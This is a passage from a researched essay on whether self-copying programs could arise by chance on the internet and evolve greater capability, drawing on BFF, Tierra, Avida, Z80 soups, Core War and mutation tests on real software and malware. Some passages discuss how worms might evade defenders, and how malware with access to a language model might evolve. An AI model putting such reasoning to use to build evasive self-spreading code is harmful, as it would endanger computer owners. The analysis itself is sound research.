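No replicator arose in SUBLEQ, a language whose single instruction subtracts one number in memory from another and jumps elsewhere in the program if the result is zero or less. The language can express any computation, including self-copying, but the shortest replicator the researchers wrote took 60 bytes. They then designed a variant that allowed a 25-byte one. In both versions, a handwritten replicator often took over the soup quickly. Without one, the soup stayed almost completely random through billions of executions. Nothing in it shifted the mix of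 bytes, and replicators were too rare for mutation to produce one.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues suspect that the length of the shortest replicator matters a great deal, though it may not be the only factor. The negative result is hard to interpret more precisely because, even if every execution had tested a fresh random program, a few billion failures would rule out only replicators more common than roughly one in a billion random programs.

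Computing power does not guarantee that a system can support self-copying. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová, 2025) shows this with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to fixed local rules. The automaton can perform any computation but provably cannot support self-copying beyond trivial cases. Its computing elements halt when they meet or enter each other's territory, so they cannot pass on information. The internet clearly does support self-copying, since worms copy themselves across it.

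### The 2026 reinterpretation

Two years later, a Google team that included two of the original authors revised the explanation. In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) developed a test that recognises individual replicators. It pairs a program with random noise, pairs the resulting copy with fresh noise, and continues for five generations. It then repeats the chain with different noise and counts how many of the 64 bytes are reliably preserved. A program counts as a replicator if at least 48 are. The team could therefore record when the first replicator appeared, even if it died out before it spread.

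| Where the programs came from | Programs tested per replicator |
|---|---|
| Random bytes, all values equally likely | 29 million |
| The soup, with programs interacting in pairs | 5 million |
| Random bytes, in the proportions the soup writes shortly before a takeover | 1.7 million |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 grouped with the instructions | 94,000 |

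The value 64 helps because it can set the two pointers exactly one program length apart. With this tuned mix, random sampling needed about 53 times fewer programs than the soup did. (The paper says 25 times, which fits the number of interactions, each of which produces two programs to test.)

These figures weaken the 2024 argument, which relied on comparing searches of very different sizes. A short run starts with 131,072 random programs, while a run of 16,000 epochs goes through about two billion altered ones. A longer search should produce more replicators whether or not interaction is a good way of producing them. The runs without mutation show that interaction is enough to produce replicators, but not that it works better than mutation.

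The new conclusion depends on the tuning, though. Knierim and colleagues also tried changing one byte in a hundred at each step, which is about the rate of change in the soup. When all byte values were equally likely, they needed 440 million programs per replicator, almost 90 times as many as the soup. With the tuned mix they needed about 990,000. But people who knew which bytes were instructions had chosen that mix, while the mix in the soup shifted on its own. An accident on a real computer wouldn't start from evenly mixed bytes either, because program files are full of working instructions.

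The counts come mainly from a later version of BFF, in which copying a byte moves the reading pointer automatically, so they may not apply to the 2024 soup. In the traced 2024 run, the first replicator appeared after about 154 million interactions, compared with an average of 2.5 million in the newer experiments. The new test may also detect short-lived replicators that the tracing missed.

A replicator still needs interaction to spread. Programs that mutate in isolation never overwrite one another, so a replicator among them remains a single program. Knierim and colleagues also blocked interactions that assembled code from pieces with a long history of copying. Replicators still appeared, somewhat more slowly under the tightest limits, but they no longer took over. Even with all copying forbidden, so that programs could change only by adding or subtracting one, about 40 per cent of runs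 produced a replicator within 50 million epochs.

How fast a replicator spreads depends on which programs can interact. In a fully mixed soup of $n$ programs, a successful replicator takes over at least half in about $\log n$ epochs. If programs interact only with close neighbours on a square grid, the time grows with $\sqrt{n}$. For 131,072 programs, a takeover requires roughly tens of epochs in the mixed soup and hundreds on the grid.

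For a self-propagating program to arise on the internet without an author, a replicator must therefore appear by chance among neighbours that it can overwrite and that will then run the copy.

### How rare replicators are

Older estimates made it seem almost impossible for replicators to appear by chance. In *Process for problem solving using spontaneously emergent self-replicating and self-improving entities*, a patent from the early 1990s, Koza and Rice calculated the odds of producing known replicators at random. The program with which Ray started Tierra has 80 instructions, each drawn from a set of 32, so a random program of that length has a 1 in $32^{80}$ chance of matching it, or about 1 in $10^{120}$. Koza and Rice acknowledged that this rough figure ignores other programs that could also copy themselves.

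Koza (1994) nevertheless obtained replicators from random programs. *Spontaneous emergence of self-replicating and evolutionarily self-improving computer programs* describes a "primordial ooze" of elements that could only attach themselves to one another. Programs emerged that reproduced alone or by combining parts of two parents. The building blocks in Koza and Rice's patent are far more powerful than machine instructions, since a single one can search the population for a piece of another program and incorporate it. Koza and Rice note that self-reproduction becomes trivial if the basic operations are too powerful.

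Amoeba, a system modelled on Tierra that A. N. Pargellis worked on, used 32 machine-like instructions. Self-copying was meant to require nine essential instructions. *Spontaneous Generation and Colony Formation in the Amoeba World* (2000) reports colonies whose members had only seven, because neighbours shared the pointers that keep track of the next instruction. With 32 instructions to choose from, needing two fewer makes the right sequence about a thousand times more likely to appear by chance ($32^2 = 1{,}024$).

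*Self-Replicators Emerge from a Self-Organizing Prebiotic Computer World* (Greenbaum and Pargellis, 2017) describes a later version in which the mix of instructions became biased before any replicator appeared. Short fragments then spread through memory, and some combined into replicators. The blocking experiments in BFF suggest some caution in interpreting this sequence, because assembly from fragments can accompany the origin of a replicator without being necessary for it.

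The most exact figures come from Avida, another experimental world of self-replicating programs. According to *Does self-replication imply evolvability?* (2015), its designers had assumed that replicators were too rare to find by chance. For *Origin of Life in a Digital Microcosm* (2017), C G, LaBar and colleagues ran every possible program of eight instructions. Avida has 26 instructions, so there are $26^8$ such programs, or about 209 billion. Of these, 914 could replicate, or one in 228 million. None of the eight billion programs with seven instructions could.

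All 914 replicators contain the same three instructions, which allocate memory for an offspring, copy one instruction, and split off the finished copy. Avida's designers had therefore supplied the basic operations of reproduction, and random generation only had to combine them into a working program. The replicators form 41 clusters in which each program differs from its nearest neighbour by one instruction. However, 20 of these clusters contain only one program, so changing any single instruction in one of those 20 programs would stop it from replicating.

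Replicators were more common among programs of nine instructions than among programs of eight. In *Information-theoretic characterization of the complete genotype-phenotype map of a complex pre-biotic world*, C G and Adami (2021) found 36,171 replicators among 5.43 trillion nine-instruction programs, or one in 150 million. That is almost 40 times as many replicators as there are with eight instructions, from 26 times as many programs.

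### How the number of trials grows with length

If a replicator needs $k$ particular bytes in a particular order, a random search takes $256^k$ trials on average to find it. A very generous search would use 15 billion machines, one for each internet connection mentioned earlier, each trying a million random strings a second.

| Bytes that must be exactly right | Expected trials | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
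| 4 | $4\times10^{9}$ | less than a microsecond |
| 8 | $2\times10^{19}$ | 20 minutes |
| 10 | $10^{24}$ | 2.6 years |
| 25 (handwritten replicator in the SUBLEQ variant) | $2\times10^{60}$ | $3\times10^{36}$ years |
| 60 (handwritten replicator in SUBLEQ) | $3\times10^{144}$ | $7\times10^{120}$ years |
| 376 (the Slammer worm of 2003) | $3\times10^{905}$ | $7\times10^{881}$ years |

This count overstates the difficulty, often enormously. Adami and LaBar (2015), in *From Entropy to Information*, consider a handwritten Avida replicator of 15 instructions. A thousand processors, each testing a million programs a second, would need about 50,000 years to find that exact program. But when they tested a billion random programs of the same length, they found 58 replicators. At that rate, the thousand processors would find one every 17 milliseconds.

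The discrepancy arises because many different programs can do the job and most of their instructions hardly matter. Adami and LaBar illustrate this with an imaginary text that replicates whenever it contains the word "origins". A random string of seven letters is that word once in about eight billion trials. A string of 1,000 letters has 994 places where the word could start, so it contains the word about once in eight million. The probability depends on how much has to be right, and the total length hardly comes into it. For an alphabet of $D$ symbols,

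$$P = D^{-I},$$

where $I$ is the information needed, measured in symbols. The 58 replicators in a billion correspond to an $I$ of about 5.1 instructions out of 15. One replicator in 29 million, the figure for uniformly random BFF programs, corresponds to only about 3.1 bytes out of 64.

An uneven mix of symbols can reduce the wait further. When Adami and LaBar drew the 15 instructions in the proportions found in known replicators, a billion programs yielded 14,495 replicators instead of 58. But some mixes can never produce a replicator, such as one that leaves out the instruction that splits off a copy.

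Nobody knows how many of Slammer's 376 bytes would have to be exactly right. If every byte must be right, the expected number of trials is about $3\times10^{905}$. If only a tenth of them must be, or 38, it falls to about $3\times10^{91}$, but the 15 billion machines would still need about $7\times10^{67}$ years. If a favourable mix made each of those 38 bytes ten times more likely to be right, they would still need about $7\times10^{29}$ years. A worm like Slammer will not arise from random bytes unless nearly all of its code is dispensable.

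Much shorter replicators exist on real computers. On Unix-like systems, an eight-character script can copy itself into a new file because the operating system provides a command for copying files. In the imagined search, random typing would produce this script in about 20 minutes.

### What the internet lacks

Even if such a script were found, something would have to run it. In a soup, the computer regularly runs every program, including each new copy. On real computers, most bytes belong to documents, pictures and other data that no processor treats as instructions. If a script copies itself into a new file, that file does nothing until a person or another program starts it. Operating systems and processors also have protections against running data as code.

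BFF programs also have an unusually easy way to reproduce. A program's neighbour lies a fixed distance away in the same string and has no protection against being overwritten. By overwriting it, the program gets space for a copy and removes a competitor. To spread to another machine on the internet, a program has to find the machine's address, send data in a form the machine accepts, and get the machine to run that data. These steps require code that a soup replicator doesn't need, which helps explain why even a small worm takes up hundreds of bytes, while a replicator on the simulated 8080 needs only two.

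Some computers do start every program in a particular folder at regular intervals. A slightly longer version of the eight-character script could double in number there each time, until its copies filled the disk. But they would all be on one machine. To reach another, the script would need the networking code that makes worms so much longer.

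## Experiments on what self-copying programs evolve into

Once a program copies itself with occasional errors, selection begins, but it does not necessarily favour intelligence. Since the early 1990s, researchers have watched self-copying programs evolve for millions or billions of steps. Most experiments started with a handwritten replicator instead of waiting for one to arise in random code, so their results apply at least as much to existing malware changing through copying errors as to a self-copying program arising without an author. The programs became faster and got better at exploiting one another. They also solved small mathematical problems, but only where the experimenters rewarded them for it.

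### Parasites and shrinking programs in Tierra

Tierra is a computer simulated in software, and its programs cannot run anywhere else. Ray explains in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* that he chose this design partly for safety, because a virus or worm that kept changing its code could be hard to eradicate. The memory holds about 60,000 instructions, and each program gets a slice of processor time in turn. When the memory is about 80 per cent full, the system starts deleting programs, mainly the oldest and the most error-prone. It also introduces copying errors by flipping about one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied.

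Ray's 80-instruction ancestor program could only copy itself. It found markers at its beginning and end, calculated its length from them, reserved that much memory, copied itself there one instruction at a time and split off the copy.

Parasites typically appeared within the first few million executed instructions. A single flipped bit could produce one by turning the marker for the copying routine into the marker for the end of the program. A program with this error measured its own length as 45 instructions, so its offspring lacked the copying routine and could not reproduce alone. But Tierra let programs run their neighbours' code, though not overwrite it, so the 45-instruction programs used the copying routine of any complete program nearby. When the parasites became too common, they ran short of hosts and died off, and the hosts recovered.

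Programs of 79 instructions then evolved that resisted these parasites, followed by a 51-instruction parasite that got round the resistance. Another type, which Ray called a hyper-parasite, took over the processor of any parasite that ran its code and made it copy the hyper-parasite instead. This drove the parasites to extinction. Later programs shrank to 61 instructions by relying on similar neighbours to reproduce, and programs of only 27 instructions then exploited that reliance. This unplanned sequence took about a billion executed instructions. All of these adaptations helped programs make more copies, but none required a program to learn.

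Tierra's rules largely determined whether programs grew or shrank. When Ray gave every program the same amount of processor time, short ones had an advantage, and in the most extreme run they shrank to 22 instructions. A program of that length copied itself in 146 processor cycles, while the ancestor needed 839. While the ancestor made one copy, a short program with enough space could have doubled five times, producing a population of 32. Other runs stopped at 27 or 30 instructions, apparently because no small change improved the programs further.

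When Ray allotted processor time in proportion to length, short programs no longer had an advantage. Programs then stayed about 80 instructions long for between 178 million and 1.4 billion executed instructions, before jumping to lengths of 400 to 800. When he favoured long programs, one run produced some with more than 23,000 instructions. But length is a poor measure of sophistication. The most intricate program Ray describes had only 36 instructions. It copied three instructions on each pass through its loop instead of one, so it spent less time checking whether it had finished. Human programmers also use this technique, which they call loop unrolling.

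Biologists had already seen a similar loss of length in a test tube. In *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule* (1967), Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman put the RNA of Qβ, a virus that infects bacteria, in a tube with the enzyme that copies it and the raw materials. They repeatedly moved a sample to a fresh tube, early enough to favour the molecules that were copied fastest. After 74 transfers, the RNA had lost 83 per cent of its length. The genes for infecting bacteria were useless in a tube without bacteria, and copying them took time.

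For a worm on the internet, though, the delay from carrying unneeded learning code may be negligible. Over a connection that carries 100 million bits a second, sending 400 bytes takes about 0.03 milliseconds and sending 10,000 bytes takes 0.8, while finding the next machine might take a second. A 10-gigabyte AI model would take more than 13 minutes to send. Selection would therefore do little to remove a small learning routine, but copying errors would eventually break a useless one, because selection wouldn't preserve it.

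### Sensing on a network of computers

Ray suspected that Tierra's world was too small and too uniform, so he extended it to a network. *Computer 'Life Form' Mutates in Evolution Experiment* (Blakeslee, New York Times) describes programs that could move over the internet among 150 computers around the world. Tierra ran in the background on each computer and paused whenever the owner was using it, so processor time varied with location and time of day. A program that moved to a paused machine was lost. Ray (1998) recorded conditions on 148 machines over 48 hours and found 37 per cent of them paused.

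The ancestor for this experiment had ten threads, which are parts of a program that run at the same time. Two did the copying. The other eight each collected data about a different machine, and together they selected where to send the offspring. Ray had therefore built in the ability to sense the surroundings, and the experiment tested whether evolution would keep it.

At first, evolution eliminated the programs' ability to sense other machines. Because of a bug, every program received data about the same few machines and none about roughly 90 per cent of the network. *Non-functional Sensory System* (Ray, 1998) describes a typical descendant that had lost the genes for sensing. It ran 256 copying threads, the maximum the system allowed, and moved to other machines at random. It executed only 125 of the 4,352 bytes it copied. Because each thread copied just 17 bytes, the program's length did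 little to slow copying, so it had become simpler without becoming short.

After Ray's team fixed the bug, the programs kept their sensing threads indefinitely and evolved many ways of choosing a machine. *Functional Sensory System* (Ray, 1998) also reports several cases in which a gene was present twice, with one version active in the copying threads and the other in the sensing threads. The two versions gradually diverged. Biologists think such duplication and divergence contributed a great deal to the complexity of animals. Ray's *Evolution of Complexity* describes a later analysis, which found that the sensing threads had split into two groups with different tasks, giving the programs three types of thread instead of two.

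Of these experiments, this one came closest to conditions on the real internet. It showed that selection can preserve an ability to gather information that uses resources, provided the information helps programs leave more copies, but not that such an ability would arise from nothing. The project also aimed for a digital counterpart of the Cambrian explosion, the appearance of many complex animals about 530 million years ago, but one additional type of thread falls far short of that.

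### Rewards for harder problems

Tierra rewarded only copying. In Avida, researchers can also give extra processor time to programs that perform calculations, which let them test how complex abilities evolve. Lenski, Ofria, Pennock and Adami (2003), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Complex Features*, started with a program that could only copy itself and rewarded nine logical functions. The hardest, called EQU, compares two numbers bit by bit and marks where they agree. Avida's only logical instruction was NAND, which gives 0 if both inputs are 1 and otherwise gives 1. Computing EQU takes at least five NANDs.

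EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations when simpler functions also earned rewards, but in none of 50 when only EQU did. If every population had had a 46 per cent chance regardless of the simpler rewards, the probability of 50 failures would have been about $4\times10^{-14}$ ($0.54^{50}$). The first programs to compute EQU usually differed from their parents by only one or two mutations, but they depended on many earlier ones, some of which had been harmful when they appeared. Rewarding the simpler functions allowed selection to favour intermediate steps towards EQU. Without those rewards, the fitness landscape would have been flat, with no advantage to any step before EQU itself, and Chatterjee and colleagues calculate that waits in such landscapes are very long.

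In a 2026 experiment with Z80 machine code, programs had to evolve the ability to copy themselves as well as to calculate. *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* describes 524,288 ($2^{19}$) random programs of 32 bytes, divided equally among 32 grids. Each grid had its own polynomial to compute, such as $n^2+n$, for whole numbers from 0 to 15. Before a program could interact with a partner, the computer tested it on three of these numbers. A program that passed had a 70 to 100 per cent chance of interacting, depending on how quickly it had finished, while one that failed had a 30 per cent chance. Passing therefore gave a program more opportunities to copy itself, but one that could calculate and not copy was soon overwritten by its neighbours' copies.

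The earliest replicators used all 32 bytes for copying, and the number of solved tasks fell as they spread. Replicators based on block copying later displaced them, as in the earlier Z80 soup. These needed as few as four bytes for copying, which left up to 28 for calculation, and the number of solved tasks then grew. Random changes broke the compact replicators less often, so they also took over when there were no tasks, though more slowly. Selection for robust copying thus freed space for other code, unlike in Tierra, where selection for fast copying removed code.

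The researchers gave each task in turn to all 524,288 programs, 32 times as many as had worked on it in the divided soup. These populations solved at most 15 of the 32 tasks, all among the simplest, and partial credit for nearly correct answers did not help. The divided soup did much better as long as about 5 per cent of pairings drew a partner from the whole population. Without this exchange, its grids solved nothing harder than linear functions, and too much exchange also reduced success.

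The exchange helped because programs that solved an easy task could move to another grid and adapt there. The useful intermediate tasks were hard to guess. Programs given tasks in an obvious order of difficulty, from $n$ to $n^2$ to $n^3$, did worse than programs given a sequence taken from the ancestry of earlier solutions, which went from $2n$ to $n^2+n$ to $2n^2+n$ and so on.

Programs solved more of the hard tasks when the computer copied them automatically than when they had to copy themselves, so self-copying used up some of their capacity. This is evidence against the idea that self-copying and intelligence naturally grow together. The tasks were all simple and closely related, which limits how far the result applies to general ability.

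Both experiments rewarded calculation directly, but a worm does not make more copies of itself by computing $n^2+n$. For general intelligence to evolve on the internet, each intermediate ability would have to help programs spread. One could imagine a worm evolving to detect idle machines, then to predict when their owners will be away, and later to guess their passwords, but nobody has shown that mutations could lead from one of these abilities to the next.

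### When learning pays

In all these experiments, populations adapted over many generations, while individual programs learned little or nothing. In the Z80 soup, a minority of programs reacted to their circumstances. One of the processor's storage cells held the input during a test and zero during an interaction, and some programs used this difference to stop early only in tests, which avoided the penalty for slow answers. To learn, a program must also store the result of an experience and behave differently later because of it.

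Learning takes time as well as extra code and memory, and a program's mistakes while it learns may reveal it to defenders. Suppose that each copy of a worm lives for one day and has to contact the right one of ten network services to spread. A fixed program has one service written into its code. A learner tries one service an hour and finds the right one after 5.5 hours on average, so it spends 23 per cent of its life searching.

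If the right service changes only once a year, fixed programs do better than learners. Suppose that after a change, one copy in a thousand happens to have the new service in its code, and that such copies double in number relative to the others every day. After ten days they are about as numerous as the others, and they don't have to search for most of the year. If the right service changes every hour, the learner wastes its time searching, because nothing it finds stays useful. Learning is an advantage at intermediate speeds. A weekly change, for example, is too fast for mutation and selection to follow, but slow enough for a program that lives for a day to use what it learns.

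Some things on the internet change at such speeds, as when administrators install updates or replace passwords. But even a changing world does not necessarily favour learning. Todd, Wilson and colleagues (1994) simulated creatures that survived in changing, unpredictable and sometimes threatening environments without sensors or internal states. A worm that contacts services at random would also choose correctly a tenth of the time without any memory. If copying takes few enough resources, the worm can make up for its misses by making more copies.

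Learning can help evolution cross a flat fitness landscape, an effect named after the psychologist James Mark Baldwin, who described it in 1896. In *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, Hinton and Nowlan (1987) simulated organisms with 20 connections in their brains. Only one combination of settings brought any advantage, and a random search would find it about once in a million attempts ($2^{20}$). In the starting population, genes fixed about half of each organism's connections, correctly or incorrectly, and left the rest open. Each organism could try up to 1,000 random combinations of settings for its open connections during its life.

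Each connection had a three in four chance of being correct or open, so about 3 organisms in 1,000 began with no wrong connections ($(3/4)^{20}$). An organism with ten correct and ten open connections had a 62 per cent chance of finding the right combination, and those that found it sooner left more offspring. Selection could therefore favour partly correct genes, which would have given no advantage without learning.

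The Baldwin effect does not explain how learning begins, because the organisms could already learn and recognise success. It can even make learning unnecessary. Once the genes specify the right answer, an organism that still has to search for it is at a disadvantage.

Unlike an animal, whose genes do not carry what it has learned, a program can copy its memory along with its code. In the worm example with a weekly change, a line of learners that starts afresh every day loses at least 23 per cent of its time to searching, while a line that inherits its parents' answers loses about 5.5 hours a week, or 3 per cent. Even with a yearly change, learners that inherit answers could beat the fixed programs, because they would adjust in hours instead of ten days, provided the disadvantage of carrying the extra code was smaller than this gain.

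Inheriting learned content would also solve the problem that short-lived programs have no time to practise, because a skill could build up over thousands of one-minute generations. But offspring would also inherit their parents' mistakes and outdated answers. The Z80 soup allowed this kind of inheritance, because any change a program made to its own bytes during a test stayed there afterwards, though its programs only evolved to compute fixed functions. A trained neural network is the extreme case of this inheritance, because copying its file also copies everything it learned in training.

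### Arms races in Core War

Competition might also make programs more capable. In biology, the Red Queen hypothesis is the idea that organisms have to keep evolving just to keep up with others that are also evolving. If every improvement on one side creates a new problem for the other, the pressure to improve need not end. A program might then do better with a general way of handling opponents than with a separate response to each. In *Provoking a Spontaneous Complexity Increase*, Ray argues that evolution can produce great increases in complexity only within a community of evolving organisms.

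Core War, a programming game from 1984, can be used to test what self-copying programs evolve into. Its programs, called warriors, share a circular memory, usually of 8,000 cells, and a warrior wins by making the others crash while it keeps running. Some warriors copy themselves across the memory, some scatter instructions that halt any program that runs them, and some search for opponents before attacking. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier attempts to evolve warriors without a language model produced some of the best warriors for very small memories, but that most of the methods did not scale up to the full game.

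Kumar and colleagues let a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, make the changes. They gave it a short manual for the game's programming language and asked it to try to improve existing warriors. A warrior the model wrote in one attempt beat 1.7 per cent of 294 human-written warriors on average. The researchers then evolved a separate warrior against each human opponent, with 1,000 steps of modification and selection. Together, these specialists could beat 89 per cent of the human warriors, but each one beat or drew with only 28 per cent on average.

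To create an arms race, the researchers evolved each new warrior against the winners of earlier rounds. Across 96 runs, the warriors on average did better as the rounds went on against 317 human-written opponents they had not met during evolution. One beat 80 per cent of them. Warriors from different runs also came to behave similarly while their code remained different, much as eyes evolved separately in mammals and insects. An arms race can therefore produce warriors that do well against a wider range of opponents than training against one fixed opponent does.

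However, change slowed down in later rounds, partly because each new opponent made up a smaller share of the competition. When warriors faced only the most recent winner, many of them formed cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Such an arms race can continue forever without producing a better warrior. Keeping up to ten earlier winners in the competition reduced the number of cycles by 77 per cent. On the internet, old opponents would remain only by accident, for example on machines that nobody updates.

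"General" here means only success against many opponents in one game. The best warriors tended to start many threads, and an opponent had to halt every one. This made them hard to kill, which is useful to a self-replicator but requires no understanding of the opponent.

The changes to the warriors in this experiment were guided by a language model trained on a great deal of human code, though Kumar and colleagues note that it had probably seen little of this particular language. They say the method could also use random mutations, but most random changes to such programs produce code that does not work, and a language model can speed up the search by orders of magnitude. The results therefore give little support to the idea that malware could evolve through copying errors. They are more relevant to malware that has access to a language model and faces imperfect countermeasures, which would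 correspond to the opposing warriors in the experiment.

Selection can also make organisms simpler when simplicity is an advantage. Yaeger (2009), in *How evolution guides complexity*, measured the complexity of neural activity in agents that evolved in a simulated ecosystem. He concludes that evolution always guided the changes in complexity, but not in a single direction.

### Why novelty stops

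Ray writes that after a long period of rich adaptation, Tierra inevitably enters "permanent evolutionary stasis". Before then, the community of programs arguably became more complex, but most individual programs did not.

Several causes could produce such a plateau. A population can get stuck where every small change makes its members worse, as apparently happened to the Tierra programs of 27 and 30 instructions. It can also run out of rewards, since an Avida program that computes all nine functions gets no reward for computing a tenth. Program size can be limited too, as in the Z80 soup, where no program could be longer than 32 bytes. Designers also decide what programs can sense and do, so a program cannot evolve to use a camera if its world has no instruction for reading one.

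The usual reply is that the experiments were tiny. Ray's long run with the unrolled loop executed 15 billion instructions. Each copy took 146 to 839 instructions, so the run produced between 18 million and 103 million births. By comparison, an estimated $10^{30}$ or more creatures have lived on Earth. The original Tierra held only a few hundred programs at a time. In *Selecting Naturally for Differentiation*, Ray agrees that digital evolution has not had enough time or space, but adds that computers may be a poorer medium for evolution than organic chemistry.

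A larger experiment would not settle the matter by itself. Ray was certain that enlarging Tierra without changing it would not end the stasis, and he valued the network mainly for its variety. The Z80 results support him, since giving one hard task 32 times as many programs did not make up for the lack of easier tasks nearby. By contrast, doubling the number of grids to 64 produced programs that could compute sixth-degree polynomials, although simple tasks and short programs still limited what they could achieve. At least part of the ceiling therefore came from the simplicity of the programs' environment.

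The internet is much larger and more varied than any of these worlds, so a plateau in Tierra does not prove that evolution would stall on the internet. But variety helps only if a program can exploit it through small changes. The network version of Tierra produced only modest increases in complexity, even though it ran on about 150 real computers, used a language designed to tolerate mutation and started with an ancestor that could already sense its surroundings.

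Ray became more cautious. Ray (1995) wrote in *A Computational Approach to Evolutionary Biology* that evolving programs could presumably become complex enough to lead to intelligent beings. A few years later, in *Evolution of Complexity*, he thought digital evolution might come within a few orders of magnitude of organic evolution or fall ten orders of magnitude short, and he saw no evidence for either outcome. He noted that the programs that had evolved by then had never contained more than several thousand bits of genetic information, while the Z80 programs of 2026 had room for 256 bits.

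## Mutation tests on real software and malware

Tierra's programs evolved in a world that Ray had designed for evolution, and he did not expect viruses and worms to evolve on real computers. He argued in 1991 that virtually none of the possible programs in ordinary machine code work, and that any mutation would almost certainly produce one that doesn't. Malware can drift only if some altered copies still run. Later tests suggest that mutations break code less often than he thought, but they give little sign that random errors add new abilities to it.

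### Why random changes break machine code

A machine instruction usually combines an operation with operands, the numbers or addresses it works on. Ray pointed out that operands make an instruction set far larger than it looks. Some versions of the Core War language have only ten operations but about $10^{11}$ different instructions when operands are included. A processor with 32-bit instructions has $2^{32}$ possible instructions, or about 4.3 billion. Tierra has 32 instructions and no numeric operands, so each instruction fits into five bits, and flipping any bit gives another valid instruction.

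Fixed addresses cause further trouble. A jump instruction in ordinary code typically contains the numeric location of the code to run next, or the distance to it. If one bit of that number flips, the jump lands somewhere else, possibly millions of bytes away. If an error inserts a single byte between a jump and its target, the jump lands one byte short. On the x86 processors in most PCs, instructions also vary in length and nothing marks where one ends, so a single wrong byte can make the processor split the bytes after it into different instructions. Tierra's jumps instead search for the nearest matching pattern of markers, which still works after the code has moved. Ray took the idea from biology, where one protein finds another by its shape, without needing coordinates.

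An error in a program file's header, which records where the code begins and how to load it, can also prevent the program from starting. Once the program is running, memory protection stops it if it tries to write to forbidden memory or run data as code. Computers catch many copying errors earlier by using checksums, which are numbers calculated from a piece of data. The 16-bit checksum on most internet traffic misses only about one random corruption in 65,536, and the sender retransmits data found to be damaged. Copying errors are therefore rare as well as harmful. Ray conceded that this brittleness might make it unnecessary to confine his organisms to a simulated computer for safety.

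### How many random edits ordinary programs survive

Ray gave no measurements of brittleness for real programs. Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2012) tested 22 programs in *Software Mutational Robustness*, including web servers, compression tools and four simple sorting programs. Together the programs had more than 150,000 lines of code, and each had a test suite, a set of checks on its behaviour. The researchers made one random edit at a time by copying, deleting or swapping pieces of a program, then ran its tests. They edited both source code, which programmers write, and assembly code, a readable form of machine instructions. They counted an edit as a neutral mutation if the program still passed every test.

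The researchers edited only code that the tests actually ran, since changes elsewhere would have looked harmless. When several edits produced identical compiled programs, they counted them as one. On average, 36.8 per cent of the mutations were neutral. The lowest figure for any program was 21.2 per cent.

Weak tests probably account for part of this. When the researchers required a sorting program only to compile and run without crashing, it passed after 84.8 per cent of edits, whether or not it still sorted. For the audio encoder oggenc, the share of neutral edits in assembly code was 22 per cent with one test suite and 72 per cent with another, which seems inconsistent with the paper's claim that robustness hardly depends on the tests. The average for the four sorting programs, 26.7 per cent, is more trustworthy because their tests covered every instruction. The researchers also examined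 35 neutral variants of one sorting program by hand, and all of them still sorted correctly. About a quarter of such edits therefore seem harmless even under strict testing.

But harmless edits need not be useful. The 35 variants included 12 that printed different spacing, ten that changed internal values without affecting the result, six that did extra or redundant work, and one that had lost an optimisation. Passing the old tests shows that a program has kept its old abilities, not that it has gained a new one, which would require correct behaviour that no earlier version had.

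Neutral mutations can still help evolution by bringing a lineage within one edit of programs that its ancestor needed several edits to reach. Schulte and colleagues made 250 successive neutral edits to a sorting program of fewer than 200 instructions, and it still sorted. Its descendants also tolerated further edits better than the original did, partly because they had accumulated useless instructions. But while every edit is neutral, nothing directs the lineage towards useful programs, because all the variants are equally fit.

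The best evidence for useful changes comes from an experiment in which researchers planted five bugs in each of 11 programs. They then generated 5,000 neutral variants of each program, without using any test that revealed the bugs. At least one variant repaired a bug in eight of the programs. In total, 12 of the 55 bugs disappeared in some variant, and 207 of the 55,000 variants (about one in 266) repaired at least one bug. A worm that fails on certain machines because of a small fault could plausibly lose the fault in this way. But no variant repaired a call to the wrong function, because the repair would have required finding the right function elsewhere in the program and supplying exactly the right inputs.

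These results contradict Ray less directly than they seem to. The edits moved whole statements or instructions that already made sense, and software then turned the edited text back into machine code and recalculated the addresses. When a byte on a disk is damaged, no software rebuilds the program this way. *Neutral Networks of Real-World Programs and their Application to Automated Software Evolution*, a dissertation that continues this work, applies mutations directly to finished executable files and reports many working variants. Recompiling is therefore not essential, but orderly edits of this kind are still less disruptive than most accidental damage.

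### Taking up functions that already exist

*Darwin Inside the Machines* (Iliopoulos, Ször and Adami, 2011), first presented at an antivirus conference in 2008, argues that malware might avoid the brittleness of machine code by acquiring new behaviour in larger pieces. Ször worked for the security company Symantec, and Adami had helped to develop Avida. The three researchers accepted that mutating machine code directly would fail. By their account, x86 code tolerates mutations only "on the order of fractions of a percent", while research with digital organisms suggests that 10 to 40 per cent of mutations should be neutral for evolution to work well.

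The gap matters because evolution usually needs several changes. If 0.5 per cent of mutations are harmless, a line of descent has about a three in a trillion chance of surviving five mutations in a row ($0.005^5$). If 25 per cent are harmless, the chance is about one in 1,000.

Iliopoulos and colleagues observed that the malware of their day changed its code but not its behaviour. Virus writers had built programs that rewrite themselves in each copy so that antivirus software cannot recognise them by a fixed pattern of bytes. A defence that recognises the behaviour still works against every copy. Natural selection could produce something new only if the copies behaved differently.

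They proposed that a program could take its variation from its surroundings. Operating systems offer programs thousands of ready-made functions, such as those for opening files or sending data. If each copy of a virus had a small chance of adding one of these functions to its own code, evolution would only have to find uses for working parts, not build them. Most additions would do nothing, and a few might help. Bacteria acquire genes from one another in a similar way.

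They predicted that selection would favour copies that behaved like legitimate software. Antivirus companies try hard not to block legitimate programs, so the more closely a virus resembled one, the less likely it was to be blocked. Detection based on behaviour would then "quickly become ineffective". They also thought there would be enough time for this evolution, and cited laboratory *E. coli* that evolved the ability to feed on citrate after about 31,500 generations. A virus that copied itself once a minute would go through that many generations in 22 days.

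The argument better explains how programs could vary than how the variations could become useful. A program cannot just insert a call to a system function, because the function needs particular inputs in a particular order. This problem is similar to the bug that no variant repaired in Schulte and colleagues' experiment. The comparison of generations also leaves out that the bacteria started with cellular machinery that had tolerated mutations for billions of years. Iliopoulos and colleagues presented the case as theoretical and did not build or test an evolving virus. They conceded that evolution might mostly produce harmless forms, and that evolving viruses might share features that defenders could learn to detect.

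Their model also requires somebody to write the component that generates the virus's new functions, so it does not describe a pure accident. They mention chance corruptions that produced working variants of circulating viruses, but these changes mainly helped the viruses escape recognition.

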